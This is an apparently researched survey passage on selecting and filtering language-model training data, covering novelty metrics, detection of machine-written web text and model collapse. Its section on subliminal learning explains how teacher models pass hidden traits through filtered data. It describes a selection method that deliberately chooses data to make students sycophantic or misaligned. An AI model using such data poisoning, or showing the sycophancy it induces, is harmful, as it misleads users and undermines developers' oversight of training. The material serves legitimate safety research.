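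The October 2026 experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own output for six generations, a setup that can lead to model collapse. In each generation the model wrote 80 documents, and 40 of them became the next generation's training data. One series of models trained on a random 40, another on the 40 for which the model was most uncertain about the next token, and a third on the 40 with the highest entropy rates. The table compares the two filters with random selection at generation 6.

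| Measure | Filter by model probability | Entropy-rate filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unique three-word sequences | +7%, not significant | +42% |
| Vocabulary | +4%, not significant | +30% |
| Repeated four-word sequences | −3%, not significant | −19% |

Filtering by model probability failed because the scores became almost identical. After one round of fine-tuning, their standard deviation fell from 2.17 to 0.13, so picking the top 40 was close to picking at random. A filter based on gzip, a file-compression program, increased both unique sequences and vocabulary by 17%. One that chose the documents with the fewest repeated four-word sequences had no measurable benefit.

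The entropy-rate filter did not protect the model's abilities, as accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 73% to about 65% in all three series. The added variety didn't seem to come from incoherent writing, since a judge model rated the filtered series 2.35 out of 5 for coherence on average and the unfiltered series 2.20. The filter scores one document at a time, so a thousand copies of a varied article would all score well, which means it can complement duplicate removal but not replace it.

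### Judge models' ratings of originality

A judge model can rate the novelty of ideas rather than wording. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from research proposals, and some of it is encouraging. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), a judge's ratings of one kind of novelty correlated at 0.68 with the average rating of three people, while the people's ratings correlated at 0.42 with one another. An average is easier to match than one person's rating because it is less noisy. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) instead compares the judge with individual experts. The judge's novelty scores differed from theirs by 1.70 points on average, and the experts' scores differed from one another's by 1.73.

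In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons between research reports, and experts agreed with one another on 58%. That test covered only ten pairs of reports and did not measure novelty separately.

Other tests are much less favourable. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts agreed with one another 60% of the time on which research questions were less obvious, but agreement between experts and judge models was as low as 22%. The experts noted that many machine-written questions copied the usual wording of a research gap without being very original. The judge models may have rewarded that wording.

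Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six judge models on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They chose highly rated papers that reviewers had called original and poorly rated ones that reviewers had called unoriginal, which should be an easy contrast. When the judges rated one idea at a time, their F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, ranged from 0.61 to 0.81. In another test, each judge was given an original human idea and a machine-written one and had to pick the novel one. Removing a sentence about what human reviewers had decided changed GPT-5.4's choice on 56% of the pairs and lowered its accuracy to below 50%.

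Giving the judges related papers helped some of them and hurt others. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, then changed its answer after reading separate papers on each concept. More reasoning barely helped. The six judges are older than today's best models because they had to be trained before the papers appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited literature search, scored only 0.78 on a set that included machine-written ideas, below the best of the older judges.

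Judge models can therefore recognise some new ideas, but their ratings depend heavily on the prompt. None of these tests measured whether a judge can find web pages that improve a language model. A judge also has no access to the whole corpus, so its ratings reflect what it learned in training rather than what the corpus lacks.

### Set diversity and marginal gain

The Vendi score measures the diversity of a whole set. It starts with a table of similarities between n texts, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones. Let λ_1 to λ_n be the eigenvalues of that table divided by n. These numbers add up to 1 and show how evenly the set is spread over different directions. Then

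Vendi score = exp(−(λ_1 log λ_1 + … + λ_n log λ_n))

The score is roughly the number of different texts in the set. Ten identical texts score 1, and ten unrelated ones score 10. Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 have λ values of 0.9 and 0.1, which give a score of 1.38.

Another measure uses the distance from each item to its nearest neighbour. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied it to image generators trained repeatedly on their own output, and found that it fell from round to round. It also correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance between new images and the training images, so models trained on less diverse sets copied more.

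Greedy selection builds a diverse subset by adding one text at a time, always the one with the largest marginal gain, because checking every possible subset of a corpus is not feasible. In a simple version, the gain is the text's quality, from 0 to 1, plus its distance from the texts already selected. That distance is 1 minus the text's highest similarity to any of them, or 1 if none have been selected yet. In the example below, A and B have a similarity of 0.95, C has a similarity of 0.40 to both, and D is unlike all the others.

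| Text | Quality | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the radiator article | 0.90 | **1.90** | – | – |
| B: the same article, reworded | 0.85 | 1.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C: a guide to boiler pressure | 0.70 | 1.70 | **1.30** | – |
| D: random characters | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |

A quality ranking would choose A and B, whereas greedy selection chooses A and C because B repeats A. But greedy selection then chooses D, the random characters.

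Greedy selection is also slow, because each choice changes the value of the remaining texts. With one set-level measure, Fan's team needed up to 78 hours to select 10% of 100,000 texts. Their own method, which gradually adjusts the probability of selecting each text, reduced the time by 98.9%.

### Novelty and noise

Random characters can score high on perplexity, distance from other texts and entropy rate, because they are about as unpredictable as text can be and unlike anything else in the corpus. A novelty measure therefore needs a quality floor, such as the condition q(x) ≥ t in the filter described at the start. Adding the quality and novelty scores isn't enough, because high novelty can make up for having no quality. In the example, a floor of 0.5 would remove D and make B the third choice.

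Ordinary junk causes the same problem. *POINTS* (2024), a paper on a model that reads images and text, reports that the most surprising fifth of its data often contained details such as game version numbers and computer serial numbers. These details may be accurate and new to the model, but learning them helps with little else.

A minimum quality score can remove the most valuable new text. A judge model can compare a claim only with what it learned in training or with the sources it is given. A correct report of an unexpected discovery contradicts much of what the model learned, so the model may treat it as an error. Lowering the minimum would keep more of these reports but also let in more false claims and noise. Proofs and computer programs are easier to filter because a developer can check whether they are correct even when they are unfamiliar to the judge.

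Another approach is to look for surprise that training can reduce. Xu and colleagues' PretrainZero favors passages that the model hasn't mastered but could still work out from the surrounding text. This would rule out random characters and most serial numbers, but probably also isolated new facts, such as a newly measured boiling point, which can't be worked out from context either.

### Methods that combine quality and diversity

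Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *QuaDMix*, combine quality scores with a balance of subjects. The method has four steps:

1. Assign each document to one of 26 subjects, and score it with three quality scorers: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and AskLLM, which asks a language model about the document.
2. Merge the three scores, using different weights for different subjects, and rank the documents within each subject.
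3. Set how often each document appears in the training data. High-ranking documents can appear more than once, and low-ranking ones appear rarely.
4. Choose the settings by training 3,000 tiny models on different versions of the data and fitting a formula that predicts their loss.

The team then trained models with 530 million parameters on 500 billion tokens. The model trained on randomly selected data averaged 32.3 over nine tasks. The table compares QuaDMix with keeping only the top-scoring documents.

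| Quality scores | Top-scoring documents | QuaDMix |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| DCLM | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| AskLLM | 35.5 | 35.2 |
| All three | 36.0 | 39.0 |

With a single scorer, balancing the subjects made little difference. Most of the gain came from merging the three scores, which worked much better than pooling the documents each scorer selected. A version tuned on training questions from five benchmarks reached 39.5. QuaDMix does not detect near-copies within a subject, so its results are better evidence about combining scorers than about novelty. Selecting more text lowered the average from 39.0 with 30 billion selected tokens to 36.8 with 90 billion and 35.1 with 180 billion, even though training went through the smallest selection about 17 times.

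Lee and colleagues combine FineWeb-Edu quality scores with a Vendi score, which measures diversity using the similarity between texts. They measure the similarity between two texts by comparing how each would change a small model's parameters. On DCLM data, the average over ten tests was 53.0 with quality alone, 52.9 with diversity alone and 54.0 with both. On FineWeb, the averages were 44.6, 45.6 and 46.5. The combined selections did better even though their texts had lower quality scores on average. But about three quarters of the gain over quality alone on FineWeb comes from one test of yes-or-no questions, so the DCLM result is better evidence of a broad improvement. Fan and colleagues also optimise both criteria together, and their selection beat the best existing one by 0.7% on average.

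Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-DPO*, add a third criterion, which is how much the model being trained learns from an example. Their August 2026 method selects fine-tuning data for models that answer questions about images:

1. Choose a varied 5% of the examples, and measure the model's loss on them before and after one temporary training step.
2. Within each batch, prefer the examples whose loss fell most, and train a small scorer on these preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss.
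3. Score every example, and convert the scores to a range from 0 to 1.
4. Select examples greedily by the sum of this preference score, a judge model's quality rating and the distance from the examples already selected.

The team tested different combinations of the criteria by using each one to select 10% of a dataset of about 186,000 examples. A score of 100 means the same performance as training on the full dataset.

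| Selection | Relative performance |
|---|---|
| Random | 95.30 |
| Preference only | 92.33 |
| Preference and quality | 93.25 |
| Preference and diversity | 99.26 |
| Quality and diversity | 100.21 |
| All three | 102.63 |

Selecting data by preference and quality scores together did worse than random selection, and adding a diversity term raised the result by more than 9 points. Sun's team suggests that the preference score favours a narrow group of easy examples and that the diversity term broadens the selection. The benefit of the preference score is less certain. Adding it to quality and diversity raised the result by 2.4 points, but replacing the model that supplied the quality ratings lowered the full method's result by almost as much, 2.1 points.

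## Filtering by human or machine origin

Developers can exclude all machine-written text only if they can identify it. This is difficult for ordinary web pages, and newer language models are making it harder.

### How much of the web is machine-written

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. The study ran the text through the detector Open Pangram, which scores it from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written), and counted pages scoring 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI authorship. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages met this threshold, but many pages in the snapshot are older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Among pages published after that, the share was 35%.

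Only 10–15% of pages have a publication date, and they aren't a random sample, so the 35% figure applies to dated pages rather than to everything new on the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and people presumably wrote nearly all of those.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted machine-written websites instead of pages. It classed a site as machine-written if language models wrote most of its informational prose, such as articles, guides and product descriptions. The researchers sampled Common Crawl sites archived since 2020 and kept the 117,069 that had at least 15 pages with enough English prose. Of these, 7.3% were machine-written. Among sites grouped by the date of their earliest sampled page, the share rose from 2.0% for late 2022 to 25.0% for early 2025, then was 20.9% for early 2026. The 2026 figure comes from only 2,839 sites. The researchers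 treat all their figures as lower bounds because they suspect that their detector misses text from newer models.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They scored 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected the results for the detectors' estimated errors. They estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The estimate was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

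| Study | What it counts | Share of the whole sample | Share of newer material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | 10% (July 2026) | 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release |
| He and Govindan | English-language sites with 15 pages of prose | 7.3% (2020 to July 2026) | 20.9% of sites first seen in early 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text | 24% (August 2026); 32.8% for English only | – |

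The 32.8% figure is more than three times the 10% figure, although both studies used Open Pangram on English pages from recent snapshots of the same archive. Part of the gap comes from the choice of pages, since the 500-character minimum removes about 42% of all pages in the archive. If Pew's sample had lost the same share of pages, none of them flagged, its figure would have risen to about 17%. The rest of the gap may come from the correction for machine-written pages that detectors miss, or from differences in thresholds and weighting. The higher figure is probably more relevant to training data because developers also remove very short pages.

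Visokay's team estimates the share of machine-written text at 29.5% for .com pages but only about 6% for .edu and .gov pages. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 80% of the mostly machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 60% of the others. Many of the mostly machine-written sites belong to small businesses, including heating and plumbing contractors, so a language model could easily have written the article about cold radiators.

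### How detectors work and where they fail

Open Pangram is a 3-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of human-written, machine-written and mixed text. Binoculars, the detector behind DeGenTWeb, needs no labelled examples. It measures how surprising a text is to one language model and divides this by how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first. Language models tend to write predictable text, so a low ratio suggests machine writing. But famous texts are also predictable to a model that has memorised them, and He and Govindan's method wrongly flagged a website that hosts the Bible.

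Short texts are harder to classify because they give a detector less evidence. In one dataset that He and Govindan cite, Binoculars missed 4% of machine-written texts with 256 tokens and 20% of those with 128. A stricter threshold mislabels fewer human texts but misses more machine-written ones. In another test, reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% of human texts increased the share of missed machine texts from 20% to 27%. Detection rates also depend on language. Binoculars caught only 15% of the machine-written text in the non-English benchmark that Visokay's team used.

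Text from new models is the hardest to detect. After the website builder Wix overhauled its product in September 2026, He and Govindan used it to generate 67 sites. Their method detected none of them, nor any of the sites they made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models. A filter based on this detector would therefore mostly remove text by older models. Pangram's commercial detector did much better, with no errors on 1,320 pages, but that test cost about $100. At that price per page, checking a billion pages would cost about $76 million, compared with roughly $200,000 using Binoculars.

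Even a fairly good detector makes many mistakes when it runs on a whole corpus. Suppose that 350 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the human pages. It removes 315 machine-written pages and leaves 35. It also removes about 33 of the 650 human pages. The table compares this case with 1,000 .edu pages, about 61 of which would be machine-written, based on an estimate by Visokay's team.

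| | 350 machine-written pages | 61 machine-written pages |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written pages removed | 315 | 55 |
| Machine-written pages left | 35 | 6 |
| Human pages removed | 33 | 47 |
| Human share of the removed pages | 9% | 46% |
| Machine-written share of the kept pages | 5% | 0.7% |

With the same detector, nearly half of the pages removed from the .edu group would be human-written. The share of mistaken removals rises when a source contains fewer machine-written pages, and university pages are among those a developer would least like to lose.

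False alarms also change the mix of the corpus, because they are more common for some kinds of text than for others. In tests by Visokay's team, Open Pangram made fewer false alarms than Binoculars on .gov and .edu pages but more on .com pages. Two developers trying to remove all machine-written text would therefore lose different human-written pages if they used different detectors.

Judging whole websites is more accurate than judging individual pages. A method by He and Govindan missed up to 15.2% of machine-written test sites in nine trials out of ten when it used one page per site. With 15 pages, it missed no more than 1.5% and wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of human sites. Those results apply to older models, and only about 9% of the sites the team first sampled from Common Crawl had enough suitable pages. Of 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14%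 shifted clearly towards machine-like text, and excluding such a site would also discard what people wrote there earlier.

### Edited text, watermarks and dates

If an engineer drafts the radiator article and a language model polishes it, whether the result counts as human or machine-written depends partly on the definition. The Pew and Visokay studies count pages that a model has substantially edited. He and Govindan try to exclude them, and in nearly every trial their method labelled at most 3 of 328 model-polished test sites as mostly machine-written. These different definitions are another reason the prevalence figures are hard to compare.

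A detector can also look for machine-written passages within a text. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for training such detectors, with about 27,700 texts in English or Russian that combine human and machine writing. In some, a language model filled in missing sentences or continued a human text. In others, a person edited a machine-written text. The dataset marks which characters came from a model. A filter could use this kind of detector to delete only the machine-written passages, but the remaining text might no longer make sense. Deleting passages would help even less with a draft polished by a model, where the model's changes are spread through every sentence.

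Watermarks would make detection easier. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which a matching program can recognise. The model's developer has to add it, and heavy editing can weaken it. Tolstykh and colleagues note that most generated text still has no watermark.

A developer can avoid having to detect machine text by using only text from before ChatGPT. Researchers who need reliably human text often do this. He and Govindan took their human examples from pages archived in 2014, and Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, used YouTube comments from mid-2018 to mid-2019. For web pages, the date when an archive saved the page is much safer to use than the publication date, which most pages don't state and some publishers falsify. Even old text isn't always human, since much of the web in less widely used languages is machine-translated.

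The main drawback of a date cut-off is that the model learns nothing from later news, research or software documentation. A cut-off also removes far more human text than a detector would. Visokay's team estimates that a developer who ignored the August 2026 snapshot would lose about three pages without machine-written text for every page that contains some, although earlier snapshots include some of the same pages.

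### Quality filters are not neutral about origin

A developer who distrusts detectors could filter by quality alone, but a quality filter can favour machine-written text even if nobody intended it to. *GneissWeb* (Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM dataset of about 10 trillion tokens of web text. One of its filters is a fastText classifier trained on 200,000 good and 200,000 bad examples. Of the good examples, 190,000 were textbooks, blog posts, stories and similar documents written by the language model Mixtral. The other 10,000 were web pages that a larger version of Mixtral had rated at least 4 out of 5 for educational value. The bad examples were web pages that the larger version had rated 1 or 2.

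The good examples were 95% machine-written, while the bad ones came from the ordinary web. The classifier can therefore separate the two groups partly by quality, but also by the words that Mixtral uses more often than people do. If a stock phrase appears in 10% of the good examples and 1% of the bad ones, finding it on a page multiplies the odds that the page belongs with the good examples by ten, regardless of the page's quality.

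The DCLM classifier has a milder version of the same problem, because its reference set combines machine-written instruction data with popular Reddit posts. IBM's team used both classifiers alongside other filters and kept about two thirds of its 15 trillion tokens, so the effect on its corpus was probably smaller than it would be with a 10% cut-off. The lists of examples don't show the size of the effect. Measuring it would require running the classifiers on human-written and machine-written pages of equal quality.

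Judge models have been tested more directly. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a judge model rated human-written and machine-written stories on 11 qualities, such as authenticity, without knowing who had written them. People found the two groups largely alike, but rated the machine-written stories significantly higher on two qualities. The judge's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 and were consistently biased towards the machine-written stories.

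Similar preferences have appeared with other kinds of text. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that models acting as reviewers preferred research papers written by models, and linked this to features such as a more varied vocabulary and longer, more complex words. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) analysed more than 94,000 judgments between human- and machine-written summaries. For all but one of the judges, the preference for machine-written summaries grew as the two summaries shared fewer words and phrases.

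There is also evidence against a general bias. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a language model rewrote human documents, and a judge from the same family showed no strong preference for the rewrites. This may be compatible with the earlier results, because a rewrite usually keeps the content and much of the wording of the original, and the preference in the summary study was weakest between similar texts. Judges may respond to what models include as well as to how they phrase it. But stories, summaries and research papers are all fairly unlike the web pages that judges rate for pretraining, so the size of the bias on web pages is uncertain.

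A filter can also affect the balance between human and machine-written text by favouring certain kinds of writing. In a September 2026 study, Tripto's team joined human YouTube comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens, did the same with comments by language models, and ran both sets through filters modelled on the GneissWeb pipeline and a similar one from NVIDIA. The team concluded that standard filters favour structured, fact-heavy text and leave social conversation underrepresented.

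This bias is against a type of text and doesn't necessarily favour machines. The human comments and the most varied machine-written documents were among those that survived best, and both scored low for educational value. The effect on a whole corpus could still be large, because casual conversation is mostly human and people often use language models to write articles and guides.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

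The strongest reason to keep track of origin is subliminal learning. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model instructed to love owls generated lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists came to like owls too. The student started from the same trained weights as the teacher but never saw the instruction, and the researchers had discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.

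Filtering also falls short when the teacher writes ordinary text. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which a teacher with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions. The researchers who created that data had filtered it with rules and a judge model, which was told the preference and asked to flag even subtle signs of it. Students trained on the filtered answers still picked up the preference.

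The effect is usually much stronger when teacher and student share a base model. Cloud's team offered a theoretical reason: if both start from the same weights, a training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any data also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

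Abilities can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered 11,000 unrelated questions. A student with the same base model became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters after training on those answers, while a control student trained on answers from a model that hadn't been taught to count letters didn't improve. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control, although it reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it on the task directly.

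But a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on number data and counted how many came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student were built from the same Pythia model, 97% passed this test, and those students' probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

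The November 2026 experiments by Feng's team also weaken the argument that the effect comes only from LoRA, which trains just a small set of added weights. With 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a student with all its weights trained named the cat its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the smallest LoRA student. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights produced strong transfer too. The team showed that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* had found weak transfer with the smallest LoRA settings because it used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every setting, and the smallest ones need a larger rate.

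Another finding from the LoRA paper still suggests the effect is fragile. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50% of answers when it received the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it received none. The students in all these experiments also trained only on data from a single source with a hidden trait. In a web corpus, such text would be mixed with the output of many other models and a much larger amount of human writing.

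### The reply of those who judge by content

People who judge text by content alone can accept these results and still reject an origin filter. A model learns only from the tokens it receives, so the teacher's trait must have left some pattern in them. Tang's team found part of that pattern by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones, matching only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. A trait may thus appear in statistical patterns that a reader would never notice. On this view, developers should inspect the content better, whoever wrote it.

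The label "machine-written" is also a poor guide to the risk that text will pass on a model's traits to the student. It covers both text from the student's own base model, which can pass on traits strongly, and text from unrelated models, which usually passes on little or nothing.

Human text can carry a hidden preference too, if a model chooses which texts to include. In a method called logit-linear selection, a model scores pairs of existing responses, each with one response that people preferred (chosen) and one they did not (rejected). For a prompt x and a hidden instruction s, such as to love owls, the score of a pair is

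w = [log P(chosen | x, s) − log P(rejected | x, s)] − [log P(chosen | x) − log P(rejected | x)]

Suppose the instruction raises the log probability of the chosen response by 0.3 and lowers that of the rejected one by 0.1. Then w is 0.4, so the pair fits the owl-loving version of the model better than the ordinary one. In Feng's experiments, student models trained on the highest-scoring pairs acquired the preference for owls, including when the pairs came from answers people had posted on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

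*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same method to choose 25,000 pairs from about 740,000. Training on these pairs made several student models more sycophantic or more broadly misaligned than training on a random selection did. An origin filter would not have prevented the Stack Exchange result, because people had written the answers. The paper also presents a way to detect such traits from the selected data, which supports the case for better inspection. The researchers chose the pairs deliberately to pass on a trait, and an ordinary quality filter would do the same only if its scores happened to favour texts that fit the trait.

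A weakness of this reply is that inspection is hard when nobody knows what to look for. Even the judge that knew the hidden preference failed to remove enough of its traces. Knowing which model wrote or selected the data can help a developer decide where to look, and this information is often easy to get for fine-tuning data. Developers who generate their own examples can record the model and its instructions, and they often use a teacher and student from the same family, where the risk is greatest. For web pages, they have to rely on a detector that makes mistakes and doesn't identify the model. Removing everything it flags would also discard good machine-written text, which can still improve a model if it is selected well.

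## Model collapse and repeated selection of machine-written text

A developer who keeps good machine-written text trains each new model partly on the output of earlier ones. The new model's output may enter the next corpus, so a small loss in one round could grow over many. Early research on this loop used no selection. Later work added a filter, first for a single round and then for many.

### Training on unselected output

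*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

The team names three causes: finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. Finite samples are enough on their own. Suppose each generation trains on M texts drawn from the previous model, and one kind of text makes up a share q of that model's output. The chance that the sample contains none of it is

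(1 − q)^M

If a kind of text makes up one in a million of a model's outputs, a sample of a million outputs has a 37% chance of containing none of it. Even a perfect model trained on a sample without it will never produce that kind of text again, so the loss is permanent. A kind that is ten times as common will almost certainly survive the first round, but its share drifts at random in every round and can reach zero later. If the loop runs long enough with no outside data, only one kind of text remains.

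To test this on a language model, the team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model read each block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, and these continuations became the training data for the next generation. Perplexity on real test text (lower is better) was 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Later generations, which trained only on machine-written text, scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance dropped only slightly.

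The paper warns about "indiscriminate" use of model output, and its experiment was indiscriminate in that every continuation went into the next training set, whether good or bad. Beam search probably made the narrowing worse, because it looks for the most probable continuation and so produces less varied text than ordinary sampling. Penalizing repeated phrases didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

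### Keeping the original data

In most of that experiment, new text replaced old text, whereas new pages on the web mostly add to the old ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two cases by pretraining language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset of the same size. One series of models trained only on the newest dataset, and the other on all the datasets so far, including the original.

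The loss on test stories rose from round to round with replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Accumulation also gives later models more training data, so the team ran a third series with datasets that grew just as quickly but came entirely from the latest model. Those models still got worse, but more slowly than with replacement.

The team explains the difference with linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship and then generates the data for the next fit. Each generation adds some new random error. If the first addition has size 1, the total after i generations is

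replacement: 1 + 1 + 1 + … = i

larger datasets from the latest model only: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/i

accumulation: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/i²

The first two sums grow without limit, though the second grows very slowly, and the third never exceeds 1.65. Under accumulation, the newest batch is 1/i of the data, so its error moves the fitted line 1/i as far, and the squared error is 1/i² as large. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the result for replacement by proving that the error diverges with probability one, not just on average.

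GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the TinyStories dataset, so the "original data" that kept these models stable was machine-written. The models needed continued access to that first dataset, but it didn't have to be human-written. Human text still matters, because repeated training that keeps TinyStories in the data can only preserve what TinyStories contains.

An error with an upper limit can still be large. When the team repeated the experiment with an image generator trained on faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the output. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that, in a linear model trained on a mixture, poor machine-written data sets a minimum error that more of the same mixture can't reduce. This minimum is proportional to the square of the machine-written share, so halving that share cuts the minimum to a quarter. The result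 assumes that nobody selects the machine-written data for quality.

Real pretraining is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. Visokay's team estimated that about a quarter of recent web pages contain machine-written text, which leaves a great deal of other material. But developers don't train on everything ever published on the web. If ten equal batches accumulate and the token budget stays fixed, the original batch gets a tenth of the training, and a filter that prefers machine-written text would reduce that share further.

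### Why scores of single texts miss the loss

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 articles on home heating, and ten of them explain back boilers, an old type of boiler that sits behind a fireplace. A few generations later, the corpus again has 1,000 articles, all accurate and well written, but none mentions back boilers. The average quality score may be the same or even higher. Scoring each article separately cannot reveal the missing topic, because no article has become worse.

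The loss of rare content is a property of the whole corpus, so to detect it a developer has to compare collections, for example by counting subjects, calculating the diversity of a large sample, or measuring how well the new model predicts older human text. The novelty condition, n(x) ≥ s, can help to keep the last few articles on back boilers, but only while they still exist to be scored.

Shumailov and colleagues found a related problem when they scored the output of later generations with their first model, which was trained on real text. A growing share of that output consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability. A filter that treats low perplexity as a sign of quality would have given much of the collapsing output better scores. The number of very improbable sequences also grew. Such a filter could remove them, but that would not restore the missing content.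 Mitchell's entropy-rate filter was also limited, since it kept the wording more varied but did not stop benchmark accuracy from falling.

### One round with a filter

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) worked out when an imperfect filter is good enough. In their simplest setting, a model assigns one of two labels to each example and mislabels a share p of them. A filter keeps each correctly labelled example with probability φ and each mislabelled one with probability ψ. A new model trains on the kept examples.

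With unlimited data, the new model learns the right rule if the filter keeps more correct examples than wrong ones:

(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ, which is the same as p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If φ is 0.8 and ψ is 0.2, the limit on the share of wrong labels is 1 / 1.25, or 80%. For example, if 700 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the filter keeps 140 of those and 240 of the 300 correct ones. Correct labels then make up 63% of the kept data, which is above the required 50%. With no filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and the limit is 50%. A perfect filter has a ψ of 0 and a limit of 100%.

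The limit depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ. A filter with φ = 0.08 and ψ = 0.02 works as well as the one in the example, although it needs ten times as many candidates to produce the same amount of data. Just below the limit, the new model agrees with the best possible classifier on every example, but just above it, the model gets every label wrong. In the team's simulations with finite data, the change was more gradual, and a weak filter could give better results with about 10,000 selected examples than with more.

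The theory's setting differs greatly from pretraining on web pages. It assumes two labels and unlimited data, so the majority label wins, whereas a model trained on web pages can learn a false statement that appears on many pages alongside the truth. The setting also takes its questions from the original source and uses the model only to generate answers, so rare questions don't disappear as they could if the model generated them too. The theory fits fine-tuning on mathematics or code better, where developers have a list of problems and a way to check solutions.

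The team ran such an experiment, training a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. An answer counted as correct if it was within 1% of the true values. The table shows how often the model was correct on new matrices.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's single most direct answer | 20.2% |
| The best of 50 candidates, picked by a perfect checker | 60.4% |
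| The best of 50 candidates, picked by the model's own probabilities | 19.2% |

The model often produced a correct answer, but the probabilities it assigned to its answers didn't identify which one was correct. Branwen's argument that recognising a good sample is easier than making one therefore holds here only for an outside checker.

Next, the team trained new models on the first model's direct answers. With no filter, a new model trained on 10 million answers, 50 times the original training set, was still worse than the model that had written them. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The team also tested checkers that let some wrong answers through at random. The new model overtook the old one once the limit in the formula reached about 65%, which corresponds to keeping every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. Taken literally, the formula would have required a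 stricter checker, because the old model got about 80% of its answers wrong. The formula ranked the filters well but predicted the break-even point only roughly.

### Stronger judges and stricter thresholds

A better model is not necessarily a better filter. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries. This model then wrote summaries for all the articles, and the team tried three ways of selecting the best ones:

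- by their overlap with the human summaries, which stands in for a perfect judge
- by the perplexity that a fine-tuned Llama 3 gave them
- by the perplexity that Llama 2 itself gave them

Selecting by overlap worked best. Training on an eighth of the machine-written summaries, chosen this way, produced a better model than training on all the human-written ones. Llama 2's own selection also produced a better model than the one that wrote the summaries. But selection by Llama 3 worked about as well as random selection, although Llama 3 was the better summariser.

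The team suggests that Llama 2 picked summaries that were easy to learn from, while Llama 3's probabilities were less related to the quality of Llama 2's summaries. When the team estimated φ and ψ for each selector, the formula ranked the selectors correctly. A developer can make the same estimate from a few hundred checked examples before training a model. The test used perplexity, though, and Llama 3 might have done better if it had been prompted to judge the summaries instead.

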